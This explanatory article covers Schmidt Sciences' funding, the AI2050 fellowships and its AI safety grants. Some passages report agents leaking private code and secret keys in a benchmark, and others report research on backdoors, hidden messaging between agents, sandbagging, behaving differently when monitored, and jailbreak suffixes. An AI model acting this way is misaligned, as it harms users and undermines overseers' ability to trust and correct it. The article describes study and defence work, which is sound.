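# Schmidt Sciences and its funding of AI research and AI safety

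## What Schmidt Sciences is, who runs it and where its money comes from

Schmidt Sciences is an American nonprofit that funds scientific research with money from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. The couple launched it in January 2024. It makes grants in five fields, including artificial intelligence. In AI, it runs AI2050, a fellowship programme for researchers that began in 2022, and Science of Trustworthy AI, a grant programme for technical work on AI safety.

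AI safety is research on how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. A central worry is misalignment, where a system reliably steers toward something other than what its developers or users intended. The safety programme finds researchers through a request for proposals, a public call for grant applications on stated questions.

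### Origin in Schmidt Futures

The Schmidts founded an earlier philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, in 2017. It funded basic science as well as scholarships for teenagers, internet access in New York and pandemic relief. In Schmidt Sciences' launch statement, the couple said the new organisation had "evolved from the core science work" of Schmidt Futures. Stuart Feldman, the chief scientist of Schmidt Futures, became president of Schmidt Sciences. The five focus areas listed in the statement are almost unchanged, except that "Cross-Science Programs" has become Science Systems.

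Several programmes, including AI2050, are therefore older than the organisation that now runs them. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2022), the tax return for 2021 of the foundation that paid for much of this work, lists grants for two more. It includes $500,000 each for two researchers in the Polymath programme, which Schmidt Sciences still runs, and about $2.7 million to France's national research centre for a sea-ice modelling project that is part of the current climate portfolio. The return also lists grants for clearing criminal records and for housing scholarships, which do not clearly fit any of the five fields.

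What became of the rest of Schmidt Futures is less clear. Granted AI, a commercial grants database, describes the change in 2024 as a dissolution of Schmidt Futures, with all its programmes going to Schmidt Sciences. The founders' own statement covers only the science work. Granted AI also has Eric Braverman continuing as chief executive, although Braverman left the foundation's board in August 2023, so its account of the reorganisation deserves some caution.

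### The legal structure

Schmidt Sciences is the successor to Schmidt Futures. According to its *FAQs*, it is a limited liability company (LLC) whose legal parent is the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation (tax number 46-3460261). The Fund is a private foundation, the American legal form for a charity funded by one family's or company's gifts and investments.

The Schmidts give money to the Fund, which invests what it doesn't spend. Staff at Schmidt Sciences look for researchers, run the public calls and recommend awards. The Fund then pays the grants, at least for the many science awards that appear in its tax returns. Schmidt Sciences applies its rules on overheads to any funding "it recommends from any source", wording that would also cover money from outside the Fund.

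The founders hold formal authority. Grantable's *The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for*, a database profile drawn from the 2024 return, lists Eric and Wendy Schmidt as the Fund's only directors, each working one hour a week, while Feldman works forty. The Schmidts can hardly be reading individual proposals in that time, so staff must be choosing most of the grantees. No public document sets out which awards need the Schmidts' personal approval.

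When Schmidt Sciences launched in 2024, the foundation seems to have brought its advisers onto its own staff. In 2021 the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation paid $11.0 million to Futures Action Network LLC, a company at the Fund's own address, for work as "grant advisor". No other contractor received nearly as much. Feldman was not listed among the Fund's officers or best-paid employees in 2023, but headed that list in 2024 as president of Schmidt Sciences, with pay of $683,667.

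A private foundation must file a public return each year, Form 990-PF, that lists the recipient, purpose and amount of each grant. An LLC wholly owned by a single charity usually counts as part of its owner for tax purposes and files no such return. The Fund's return lists Schmidt Sciences' president, which suggests that this applies to Schmidt Sciences. Outsiders can therefore look up individual payments but not separate accounts for Schmidt Sciences. The returns also appear late, with the 2021 return submitted on 14 November 2022. The latest published figures are for 2024, which is too early to cover most of the AI awards described below.

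### The Fund's accounts

The figures in the table are in millions of dollars and come from *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*, an extract from the Fund's tax returns by ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom.

| Year | Contributions received | Total expenses | Charitable disbursements | Total assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 335.3 | 57.8 | 50.1 | 1,055.7 |
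| 2021 | 359.5 | 78.3 | 60.2 | 1,715.6 |
| 2022 | 23.3 | 186.1 | 160.4 | 1,117.7 |
| 2023 | 233.7 | 374.7 | 254.7 | 1,403.0 |
| 2024 | 255.3 | 313.0 | 315.9 | 1,589.5 |

The Fund's charitable spending grew about fivefold between 2021 and 2024. In 2024, new gifts supplied 63% of its revenue, and asset sales supplied most of the rest. A private foundation is legally required to pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year, which for the Fund came to $66.7 million in 2024 by Granted AI's figures. The Fund spent almost five times that amount.

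The two spending columns differ because total expenses follow the foundation's books, which can count a grant when the foundation promises it, while charitable disbursements count only cash paid out. The $120 million gap in 2023 probably reflects grants promised that year for later payment, since the Fund's liabilities also doubled that year.

The same difference probably explains why Granted AI gives two figures for the Fund's giving in 2024, $228.7 million as "total giving" and $244.1 million as "grants paid". The larger figure is most likely the cash paid out, and the smaller one the value of grants recorded in its accounts. If $244.1 million is the cash figure, about $72 million of the Fund's charitable spending in 2024 went to staff, administration and programmes that it runs itself. Granted AI also reports a "peak" of $374.7 million in giving for 2023, but that is the Fund's total expenses,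 including salaries.

Neither figure is the budget of Schmidt Sciences. In 2024 the Fund gave $10 million towards the Obama Presidential Center and $3 million to Lotusland, a garden in Santa Barbara, for an employee assistance endowment. Another $5.9 million went to 305 young people in Rise, a talent competition for teenagers, according to Kindora's *Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation*, a database profile that labels the 2024 grants "2025". The Fund's payroll also includes the heads of other ventures, among them the Special Competitive Studies Project, which makes recommendations on American competitiveness in AI and other technologies. All of this would make the Fund's giving too high as an estimate for Schmidt Sciences, while money that Schmidt Sciences recommends from other sources would make it too low. No published source shows how much of that money there is. Schmidt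 Sciences' *2025 Impact Report*, its first, doesn't provide a full account either, and in it Feldman calls the report "not a comprehensive accounting of everything we support".

### Who runs it

Feldman signed that report as President and Chief Scientist and was still president in November 2026. He is a computer scientist best known for writing Make, a tool that programmers have long used to build software from its parts. According to Schmidt Sciences' staff biography, *Stuart Feldman*, he is responsible as president for creating fellowships, supporting new research projects and starting larger research platforms.

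Mark Greaves leads the AI work as Executive Director, AI and Advanced Computing, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Mark Greaves*, a staff page from mid-2026. Greaves came from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where the job was to build and manage large AI research programmes for the US government. Ryan Gajarawala, an associate, runs AI2050, including its selection of fellows, and helps with the safety programme, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Ryan Gajarawala*.

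The AI team appears to be small. In March 2026 Schmidt Sciences advertised for a scientist to provide technical leadership across its whole AI centre, which it also calls an institute. According to the advert, *Senior Program Scientist, AI and Advanced Computing Institute* (2026), the post reports to a "Director of the AI Institute", who may be Greaves under another title or a second manager. Another copy of the advert from Schmidt Sciences lists duties that include helping to design multi-year research agendas and managing three to five programme and visiting scientists. Schmidt Sciences also planned to hire up to four fellows in 2026. Their possible subjects include communication among AI agents and using computer hardware to verify that parties to an AI agreement are keeping it.

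Schmidt Sciences reviews thousands of proposals a year across all its fields and reserves the right to use AI tools to evaluate them. Its contracts bar the suppliers of those tools from training on the text. It doesn't accept unsolicited proposals, so a researcher needs an open call or an approach from staff. A lead researcher may submit at most two new proposals to any call in a calendar year. Grants normally exclude indirect costs, the share that universities take for buildings and administration. Where an agreement does allow them, they are capped at 10% of the award, and a programme manager or another office must approve the rate beforehand.

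### The five centres

Schmidt Sciences works in AI and Advanced Computing, Astrophysics and Space, Biosciences, Climate, and Science Systems. *Braver, Newer Science* (Mahesh, 2025), a set of slides by a Schmidt Sciences staff member, lists Andrea Hodgson as the contact for biosciences, Arpita Roy for astrophysics and Venkatramani Balaji for climate.

Some of the other centres work on a much larger scale than the AI grants. The astrophysics centre is building a space telescope with a wider mirror than Hubble's and three observatories on the ground, and aims to have all four working by 2029. Schmidt Sciences' *News and Updates* includes three climate awards announced between October 2025 and August 2026: $45 million for research on the carbon cycle, $33 million for an account of the world's fresh water and $26 million for turning climate models into practical decisions. The biosciences centre's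 work includes looking for ways to make useful materials from farm waste and seaweed. Science Systems supports people and tools across disciplines, and in September 2026 it committed "up to" $20 million to eight new Polymaths. The amount paid may be less, so totals based on announcements could be too high.

The AI centre divides its work into three areas, according to Schmidt Sciences' March 2026 advert. "AI for Science" aims to speed up discovery. "Science of AI" covers understanding and controlling AI systems, and includes both AI2050 and the safety programme. "Beneficial AI" covers the technology's wider effects on people. The centre was also exploring computer hardware without transistors, and interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model.

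### AI grants outside the fellowships and the safety programme

Much of the Schmidts' AI money is unrelated to safety. The largest such programme places postdoctoral researchers in universities to apply AI to the natural sciences and engineering. Schmidt Futures announced it in 2022 as a pledge of $148 million, within a wider commitment of $400 million. The payments on record are much smaller, as expected for a single year of a long programme. Kindora lists $2.9 million to Oxford, $1.8 million to Michigan and $1.3 million to Imperial College London, about $6 million in total, and other universities also take part. The University of Chicago's *Welcoming the Fourth Cohort of Eric and Wendy Schmidt AI in Science* describes one new fellow who is developing methods to classify head and neck cancers from microscope slides, and another who combines radar and ice-core data to study how ice flows.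 Schmidt Sciences files its news about these fellows under Science Systems, so the AI centre's awards alone would understate how much the organisation spends on AI.

Through its Humanities and AI Virtual Institute, Schmidt Sciences awarded $11 million in December 2025 for research that applies AI to subjects such as history and art. In October 2026 it gave another $10 million to a single large programme in the field, according to its homepage, *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*. Together, the two awards are about twice the $10 million that the safety programme started with in February 2025. Research on AI and employment, funded under the name AI at Work, received a little over $3 million in January 2026.

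The Fund's 2024 return lists two larger payments to AI organisations. Kyutai, an AI laboratory in Paris, received $10.4 million in general support, and FutureHouse received $10 million for a programme to build an "AI scientist". The grant list does not show which Schmidt body chose the recipients, so counting these payments as Schmidt Sciences' AI spending would be a guess.

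## The AI2050 fellowships

AI2050 funds individual researchers, whom Schmidt Sciences names in yearly cohorts. Schmidt Futures launched the programme in February 2022, when Eric and Wendy Schmidt pledged it $125 million over five years. Eric Schmidt co-chairs it with James Manyika, a Google executive who had been an unpaid adviser to Schmidt Futures since 2019.

All fellows work on part of one question: if AI has proved "hugely beneficial to society" by 2050, how did that happen? The idea is to start from a good outcome and work backwards to the problems people must have solved to get there. Manyika compiled a list of those problems, and each award supports work on one or more of them.

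### The hard problems list

Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* sorts ten problems into four groups. The wording below summarizes the June 2023 version.

| Group | Problems |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 1. Overcome the scientific and technical limits of current AI<br>2. Make AI systems reliable, secure and worthy of trust<br>3. Keep increasingly powerful systems under control and aligned with people |
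| Impact | 4. Use AI on great challenges such as health and climate<br>5. Deal with AI's economic effects<br>6. Give more countries and people a part in developing AI |
| Responsibility | 7. Deploy AI responsibly in different settings and cultures<br>8. Manage misuse of AI and competition between countries and companies |
| Co-evolution | 9. Help governments and other institutions keep up with AI<br>10. Work out what it means to be human in the age of AI |

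Problem 3 is closest to what AI safety researchers usually work on. Its examples include wrongly specified goals, systems that rewrite themselves and catastrophic risks. Problem 2 covers reliability and security, but also bias, toxic outputs and misinformation. Problem 8 concerns governance, including treaties that countries can verify and races in which developers neglect safety to get ahead.

Problem 1 may work against all of these. Its goal is more powerful AI, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Many safety researchers worry that such progress will outpace their own. Manyika groups problem 1 with problems 2 and 3, under the aim of making AI both more capable and safe.

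The list is a poor measure of the programme's success because it is hard to tell when a problem on it would count as solved. Manyika uses "solve" to mean anything from a full solution to enough progress to stay well ahead of a problem as AI advances. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on all ten and saw hope for partial solutions, provided that researchers first narrow the problems down.

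### How AI2050 chooses and pays fellows

Researchers can't apply for the fellowships because AI2050 selects fellows through closed nominations, according to its *Fellows Community*. Its description of the process doesn't name the nominators. When the programme launched, Schmidt and Manyika were to make the funding decisions, with Manyika acting in a personal capacity, according to City A.M.'s *Former Google boss launches $125m philanthropic fund to tackle AI issues*. Schmidt Futures also planned a group of outside experts to support the programme, starting with people who had helped with the list or written for a journal issue that Manyika edited.

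A closed nomination process spares researchers from writing proposals that fail, but it probably favours people the nominators already know. Most fellows work at universities. Exceptions include Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research institute FAR.AI.

AI2050 has two fellowship tracks. Senior fellowships go to established leaders in their fields, and the programme generally reserves five a year. Early-career fellowships go to postdoctoral researchers and academics without tenure, with fifteen places a year. Recent cohorts have exceeded both numbers.

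Fellows in the first two early-career cohorts could each receive up to $300,000 over two years. The awards now last three years. Weiyan Shi, a 2025 fellow who works on the safety and effectiveness of language models, received $500,000, according to Northeastern University College of Engineering's *Shi Named AI2050 Early Career Fellow*. If that amount is typical, early-career funding has risen only from a maximum of $150,000 a year to about $167,000.

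Senior fellows may have less to spend each year than before. The seven named in 2023 shared up to $7 million, or about $1 million each, and senior awards formerly lasted two years. David Danks, a 2026 senior fellow, will receive $1 million over three years.

In return, fellows carry out a specific project and attend an annual gathering. AI2050 describes the work it supports as open-source and published. *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026) reports that fellows may also receive extra money for computing and for joint projects with each other.

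### Cohorts and announced sums

Most of the sums below come from announcements by Schmidt Futures (2022) and Schmidt Sciences (March 2024, December 2024 and November 2025). The 2023 figure for senior fellows is from the University of Toronto Faculty of Law (2023), and the 2026 figure is from Kohlhaas.

| Announced | Senior fellows | Early-career fellows | Announced sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 5 | – | None given |
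| November 2022 | – | 15 | Up to $4 million |
| November 2023 | 7 | – | Up to $7 million |
| March 2024 | – | 19 | Up to $5.5 million |
| December 2024 | 5 | 20 | Up to $12 million |
| November 2025 | 7 | 21 | More than $18 million |
| October 2026 | 6 | 22 | Up to $16 million |
| **Total** | **30** | **97** | **About $62.5 million** |

The announced awards total half of the $125 million pledge. If the first five senior fellows each received $1 million, a guess based on the 2023 awards, the total would be $67.5 million, or 54% of the pledge. The pledge's five-year period ends in February 2027.

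Some of the gap may be money for computing, joint projects and events, which the programme pays for on top of the basic awards. Staff costs could also count towards the pledge. Or the Schmidts may be spending more slowly than they planned. The awards made in 2026 will run into 2029, and most of the announced sums are upper limits, so fellows must have received well under $62.5 million by late 2026.

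The rise from $12 million in 2024 to $18 million in 2025 comes almost entirely from the longer awards. Funding for each of these cohorts averages about $6 million a year. The 2026 cohort averages at most $5.3 million a year, for the same number of fellows as in 2025.

### Three projects

Gleave's project is about hidden behaviours in AI models. An attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and a model could also acquire a harmful aim by accident during training. According to AI2050's *Fellows Community* page on the project, Gleave's team will first build models with hidden behaviours on purpose, then develop tools to find and remove them. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can check whether a tool has found it. However, a planted behaviour may be easier to detect than one that arises by accident, so a tool that works in the laboratory might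 not work on a frontier model. FAR.AI's *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025) compares the work to security teams attacking their own software to find its flaws.

Chris Maddison, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, works on drug discovery, where the most useful measurements are scarce and expensive to verify. This makes it hard to train a model on them. Maddison plans to develop methods that learn from several kinds of scientific measurement together and get more out of existing data, according to the University of Toronto Department of Computer Science's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery*. If the methods work, they would help researchers find new medicines faster but would do little to make AI itself safer.

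Danks is a philosopher and data scientist at the University of Virginia. Developers try to build AI that reflects what people value, but UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship* describes a possible feedback loop in which using AI may then change those values. This complicates attempts to align AI with human values, since a system could come to match people's values partly by changing them. Danks aims to produce both theory and practical guidance for designers and regulators.

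These three projects are recent, and their announcements describe plans. As results of earlier fellowships, Schmidt Sciences has pointed mainly to fellows' careers and new organisations. Jacob Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, and Kelly Chibale, who works on drug discovery in Africa, won a Royal Society prize. Many senior fellows were prominent before AI2050 chose them, so it is hard to tell how much the money contributed. The link is probably clearest for Daniela Rus, whose fellowship work was on "liquid" neural networks, small networks that can keep learning after their initial training. Rus also founded a company, Liquid AI, based on the same line of research.

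### How much of AI2050 is safety research

AI2050 labels each fellow with a hard problem. Gleave's label is "Assurance", which corresponds to problem 2. Roger Grosse, a 2024 senior fellow who also works on Anthropic's alignment team, has the label "Alignment" in AI2050's *Fellows Community*.

Grosse is looking for ways to put an upper limit on the chance of rare harmful behaviours that testing may miss. Counting the labels would give a misleading share because problem 2 also covers bias and misinformation.

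For this estimate, a fellow counts if their announced project mainly aims to find, measure or prevent harmful behaviour by AI systems, whether caused by error, attack or misalignment. Projects on privacy, human values or how models work in general don't count. The sample is 19 of the 56 fellows in the 2025 and 2026 cohorts.

Four of the eight sampled from 2025 meet the rule:

- Gleave, on hidden behaviours.
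- Shi, on the safety of language models.
- Christian Schroeder de Witt, on AI agents that secretly exchange messages or conceal what they can do, as described in Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship*.
- Surbhi Goel, on predicting when an AI system will fail in conversation so that it can avoid risky decisions, according to The American Bazaar.

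Five of the eleven fellows sampled from 2026 do. According to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, Francis Bach is designing outside audits of AI systems' actions, Sahar Abdelnabi studies excessive trust between AI agents, and Maksym Andriushchenko works on measuring capabilities and risks. The other two are Andrea Bajcsy, who wants robots to foresee the results of their actions and ask for help, and Daniel Fried, who studies how AI agents can verify each other's commitments.

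Nine fellows out of 56 is 16%. This is a minimum because it assumes that no one outside the sample works on safety, which is unlikely. Dawn Song (2025) and Florian Tramèr (2026) are both outside the sample and well known for research on AI security. But the sample leans towards safety, and many of the remaining 2025 fellows come from biology, chemistry and physics. A reasonable guess is that about a quarter of the fellows in the two cohorts work on safety. A looser rule that also counted Danks, Krishna Pillutla's work on privacy and Surya Ganguli's work on how models learn would raise the minimum to 21%.

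### Whether it counts as safety funding

People disagreed early on about whether AI2050 was an AI safety program. Pablo's *Schmidt Futures* at one point described it as supporting "AI safety researchers". The entry is on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. An editor objected that AI2050 was "not really for AI safety" and put ethics and safety together at "very roughly 40%". The editor did not explain the estimate, but it happens to match the first five senior fellows. Stuart Russell was working on provable safety and John Tasioulas is an ethicist, while the other three worked on economics, large AI models and liquid neural networks.

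One complaint is that the programme is too optimistic. Its question assumes a good outcome, and when Schmidt Sciences announced the 2025 fellows, Eric Schmidt called AI "underhyped", especially in its potential to benefit humanity. But people can ask what a good outcome would require even if they think it is unlikely. The list includes catastrophic risks, and the fellows include Russell and Hendrycks, two of the best-known people warning about them. Schmidt's statement for the 2026 cohort also put more weight on danger, praising researchers who "confront risks before they become crises".

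The complaint about breadth is harder to answer, though the founders gave reasons for the breadth in 2022. Eric Schmidt recalled that nobody in the early days of social media had expected it to disrupt elections, and he wanted to prepare for side effects of AI that were equally hard to foresee. He also argued that many people raised concerns about AI while very few worked on solutions, according to Zawya's *Ex-Google Eric Schmidt launches $125mln fund to back AI research*. Manyika hoped the list would draw talented people into the field while they could still influence how AI develops.

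These are good reasons to fund economists and philosophers alongside computer scientists, because AI that stays under human control could still leave many people poor or badly governed. But they don't make drug discovery a form of safety research, or resolve the concern that work on problem 1 could bring the risks sooner. Schmidt Sciences also distinguishes its safety programme from AI2050. In slides published by the National Academies, it describes the safety programme in terms of testing language models and AI2050 in terms of benefit to society.

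So counting part of AI2050 as safety funding makes more sense than counting all or none of it. A quarter of the sums announced for 2025 and 2026 would be about $8.5 million over three years, if safety fellows receive average awards. Some people overlap with the separate safety programme, since Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists Andriushchenko under that programme too.

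## The AI safety grants and how their research agenda changed

Schmidt Sciences' separate safety programme pays for technical research on frontier models, mainly by academics and nonprofits. It was called SAFE-AI in a draft research agenda of September 2024 and AI Safety Science when Schmidt Sciences announced the first grants in February 2025, and is now called Science of Trustworthy AI. Over the same period, its focus has widened from testing models to include changing how they behave and overseeing systems more capable than their overseers.

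### Why Schmidt Sciences funds outside researchers

AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, the Schmidt Sciences programme's web page, argues that companies still have weak incentives to do the basic science. A more capable model brings in revenue quickly, while a better understanding of why models fail may take years to pay off and also benefits competitors. Schmidt Sciences calls such knowledge a "global public good", which everyone can use whether or not they helped pay for it.

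University researchers could do this work, but many lack the money and computing power. Michael Belinsky, who then led the programme, said in Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) that philanthropists, AI companies and governments were all underfunding the field.

Philanthropic funding is harder to justify for safety problems that companies already have good reason to fix. A company that hopes to sell a model to hospitals, for example, has a good reason to make it accurate. Yet Schmidt Sciences' draft agenda, *SAFE-AI* (2024), included plans to fund tests for inaccuracy, privacy problems and other weaknesses that were keeping language models out of industries such as education and healthcare. The case for philanthropy is stronger for failures that customers wouldn't notice, or that would appear only in later, more capable models,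 and the programme has since moved towards these.

### The first two rounds

In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. Later that year, it said it had awarded "more than $10 million" in total.

The grantees included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the Mila institute in Quebec; Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and author of "AI Snake Oil"; and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who also sits on OpenAI's board. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, gave grantees computing power, and OpenAI gave them access to its models. This help probably mattered a good deal, because $370,000 can support a small university team but buys little large-scale computing.

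Twelve of the 27 project titles mention agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. Other projects look for better ways to design tests, or study attacks that get around a model's safety training.

Schmidt Sciences opened its next call on 13 March 2025, on inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Developers had previously improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more data. With "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, they found that a model could also do better by working through a problem in many written steps before answering. In *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), Schmidt Sciences said it expected this approach to create new kinds of failure as well as new safeguards.

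The written steps could be one such safeguard, since people can read them for signs of trouble. But this only works if the steps are faithful, meaning they reflect how the model reached its answer. At least five of the 20 projects that Schmidt Sciences lists for this round are about whether people can trust or understand a model's written reasoning. Another looks for Hawthorne effects, which are changes in behaviour caused by being watched.

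Applicants had to name the most critical safety problem or opportunity in the area and explain their approach in no more than 500 words. Schmidt Sciences then invited some of them to submit full proposals. It wanted quick results, so projects were to last 12 to 18 months. Each could receive up to $500,000.

At that maximum, the 20 projects would cost $10 million, but the real total is probably lower. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). If that grant is typical, the round cost about $6 million. Caliskan studies when and why language models show motivated reasoning, the human habit of arguing for a conclusion one already prefers.

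### The 2026 call

The Science of Trustworthy AI call opened on 18 February 2026, according to Granted AI, and closed on 17 May. Researchers could apply for up to $1 million, or for $1 million to $5 million or more, over one to three years. A single $5 million grant would equal half of the first round's total funding. Schmidt Sciences was most interested in the larger projects, especially those that could change "what the field believes is possible".

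For the larger grants, Schmidt Sciences gave priority to projects that were a main focus for their lead researchers. It also preferred teams from several laboratories and offered them computing resources, help from software engineers and credits for commercial models. Applicants had to describe actual experiments and state what people would learn if the project failed.

Schmidt Sciences planned to notify applicants in summer 2026, but in mid-November its homepage listed no awards from the call. It may already have told the winners privately. These grants can take a long time to become public. Caliskan's laboratory, for example, announced the inference-time award in April 2026, nearly a year after the deadline for first-stage applications.

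### From testing models to changing them

The 2024 draft starts from the lack of a reliable way to tell whether a language model was safe. Researchers had built many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, but often without a clear scientific basis, and new models quickly made them outdated. Schmidt Sciences wanted principles for designing tests that would work on many models and stay useful as the technology changed.

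One obstacle is contamination. A model's training text may include the test questions, so a high score can reflect memory instead of ability. Another is that results from a small or openly available model may not hold for a frontier model. The draft also covered sandboxes, closed environments where researchers can let an agent misbehave without affecting the outside world.

Schmidt Sciences' 2026 agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, keeps many of these questions but organises them around misalignment. It defines a system's goal as whatever the system reliably steers toward in different situations, so researchers can study goals without first settling whether a model has intentions like a person's.

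A model can acquire the wrong goal in two ways. Suppose developers want a helpful assistant but train it to win users' approval. Flattery also wins approval, so the training target is wrong, which researchers call misspecification. Now suppose the developers reward only helpful answers, but every helpful answer in the training examples also pleases the user. The model could learn either to help or to please, because both goals fit the training data. This is underspecification, and it may only become clear which goal the model learned when a user is wrong and doesn't want to hear it.

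The 2026 agenda has three aims:

- **Forecasting misalignment.** Researchers would look for early signs of later failures and study how risks grow with model size, inference-time compute and access to tools.
- **Measurements and interventions that generalise.** Tests should say something about behaviour outside the laboratory, and training methods should change what a model learns as well as what it says.
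- **Oversight of more capable systems.** People need ways to supervise AI whose work they can't check directly. This aim also includes multi-agent safety, on which Schmidt Sciences managed a separate joint call in 2026.

Methods for the third aim include dividing a hard task into pieces that people can check, having models debate each other in front of a judge, and using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Most research on these ideas had been theoretical, but Schmidt Sciences argues that models are now capable enough for experiments. It wants to know when the methods fail, for instance because a model behaves differently when monitored.

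The table compares the exclusions in the two agendas.

| Excluded in 2024 | Reason given in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk, such as help with biological weapons or AI that copies itself | None | No general exclusion, but no direct tests that need security clearance or dangerous materials |
| New methods for making AI safer | None | A central aim, though filters on a model's inputs and outputs are excluded |
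| Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its flaws | It is engineering, not basic science | Allowed if it contributes to the science of robustness |
| Ethics, policy and governance | Other grants would cover them | Policy and governance still excluded |
| Conventional formal verification, or mathematical proof that a system meets a specification | It probably wouldn't work for important properties of the largest models, and a British programme planned to fund it | No longer on the list of exclusions |

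Schmidt Sciences has therefore largely dropped its exclusions on catastrophic risk and new safety methods, and has loosened the one on red-teaming. It no longer rules out formal verification, but none of the agenda's questions are specifically about it.

Schmidt Sciences promised in 2024 to revisit its list and expected methods for reducing risks to become relevant "in later stages of the program". Its 2026 agenda doesn't explain each change. The general reason it gives for funding new methods is that existing ones often improve a model's surface behaviour but fail in unfamiliar situations or under attack. It gives no comparable reason for admitting research on catastrophic risk.

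The inference-time call partly changed the research agenda. Schmidt Sciences added "improving" the safety of language models to the programme's goal of testing them, and excluded research on catastrophic risk only if it was unrelated to inference-time compute.

The limits seem to have been loose even in the first round. Two project titles, "Formalizing Prompt Injection Defenses" and "Tracing and Eliminating Harmful Capabilities Across Model Generations", sound like work on making AI safer, although Schmidt Sciences had said that some such work would follow naturally from research on testing.

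New exclusions include watermarking and work on products close to market. Projects only about interpretability are ineligible because they have their own pilot programme, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*.

The new agenda is closer to the concerns of researchers who fear people could lose control of advanced AI, but its success will be harder to judge. Researchers can check a benchmark's forecasts against later failures, whereas it is much less clear how they could show that a training method has changed a model's underlying goal. Schmidt Sciences lists this as an open question.

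### What makes a safety test useful

Schmidt Sciences warns applicants that it is unlikely to fund a new benchmark without a credible argument for its validity. It is mainly interested in construct validity, which means that a test measures the property it is meant to measure, and predictive validity, which means that the test's results predict how a system will behave in real use.

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), a paper from one of the first 27 projects, introduces a benchmark of 356 office tasks for AI agents. Its acknowledgements list both the AI Safety Science programme and DARPA, the American military's research agency.

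The researchers wrote 80 tasks by hand, used GPT-4o to produce variations and checked all the results themselves. The agents worked in a sandbox with real tools, including a web browser, a file system and a command line. They could also exchange messages with simulated colleagues and customers, some of whom tried to manipulate them. In one task, a fired employee asks the agent to make a company's private code public, and several models did so.

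If a company chose an office assistant using only the tasks with openly malicious users, its test would have poor predictive validity for ordinary office work, because most office workers mean well. The test would have good construct validity as a measure of whether an agent resists open malice. Claude Sonnet 3.7 would look like a good choice, since it behaved unsafely in 30% of these tasks, against 65% for GPT-4o. But on tasks with well-meaning users, it behaved unsafely 85.7% of the time, the highest rate of the seven models tested.

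In the benign tasks, unlike the malicious ones, the user asks for something reasonable, but the easiest way to do it is unsafe. GPT-4o, for example, put a secret access key into a program's code, where others could find it. Teaching a model to refuse bad requests doesn't prevent this kind of failure, because the request itself is reasonable.

Across all task types, the rate of unsafe behaviour ranged from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. These figures exclude tasks where the agent got stuck before it met any danger, for instance because it couldn't log in to a website. With those tasks included, the rates are roughly 30% and 41%. All seven models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how current agents behave.

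The results also depended heavily on the grading method. The percentages above come from GPT-4.1, which read each agent's reasoning and actions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also wrote programs that checked afterwards for actual damage, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. By this measure Claude Sonnet 4 still had a rate of 49%, but the rate for o3-mini, which was the worst model under GPT-4.1's grading, fell to 32%. This may be because the programs miss failed attempts, which favours an agent that tries to do something harmful but isn't competent enough to finish.

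GPT-4.1 was not a dependable judge either. Two human experts reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's attempts and found unsafe behaviour in 72% of them, while GPT-4.1 found it in 36%. The true rates are therefore probably higher than the published ones. This is useful evidence on the 2024 draft's question of how far researchers can trust language models to grade other models.

It is still uncertain how well the benchmark predicts agents' behavior in actual use. Its tasks contain deliberate hazards and the agents' colleagues are simulated, so an unsafe rate of 49% doesn't mean that an agent would cause harm in about half of its tasks at a real company.

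### Research on attacks and guardrails

Kolter's work concerns attacks that are designed to get past one model's safety training but often work on separately developed models too. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025), which Kolter co-wrote, linked this to how models internally represent requests that they should refuse. The subject closely matches a first-round project on "adversarial transfer", but that alone doesn't establish that Schmidt Sciences paid for the paper.

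Bengio's project is about a guardrail, a separate AI system that checks another system's actions before they take effect. The guardrail would be a "Scientist AI", designed to understand and predict the world without pursuing aims of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a version that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is above a set limit.

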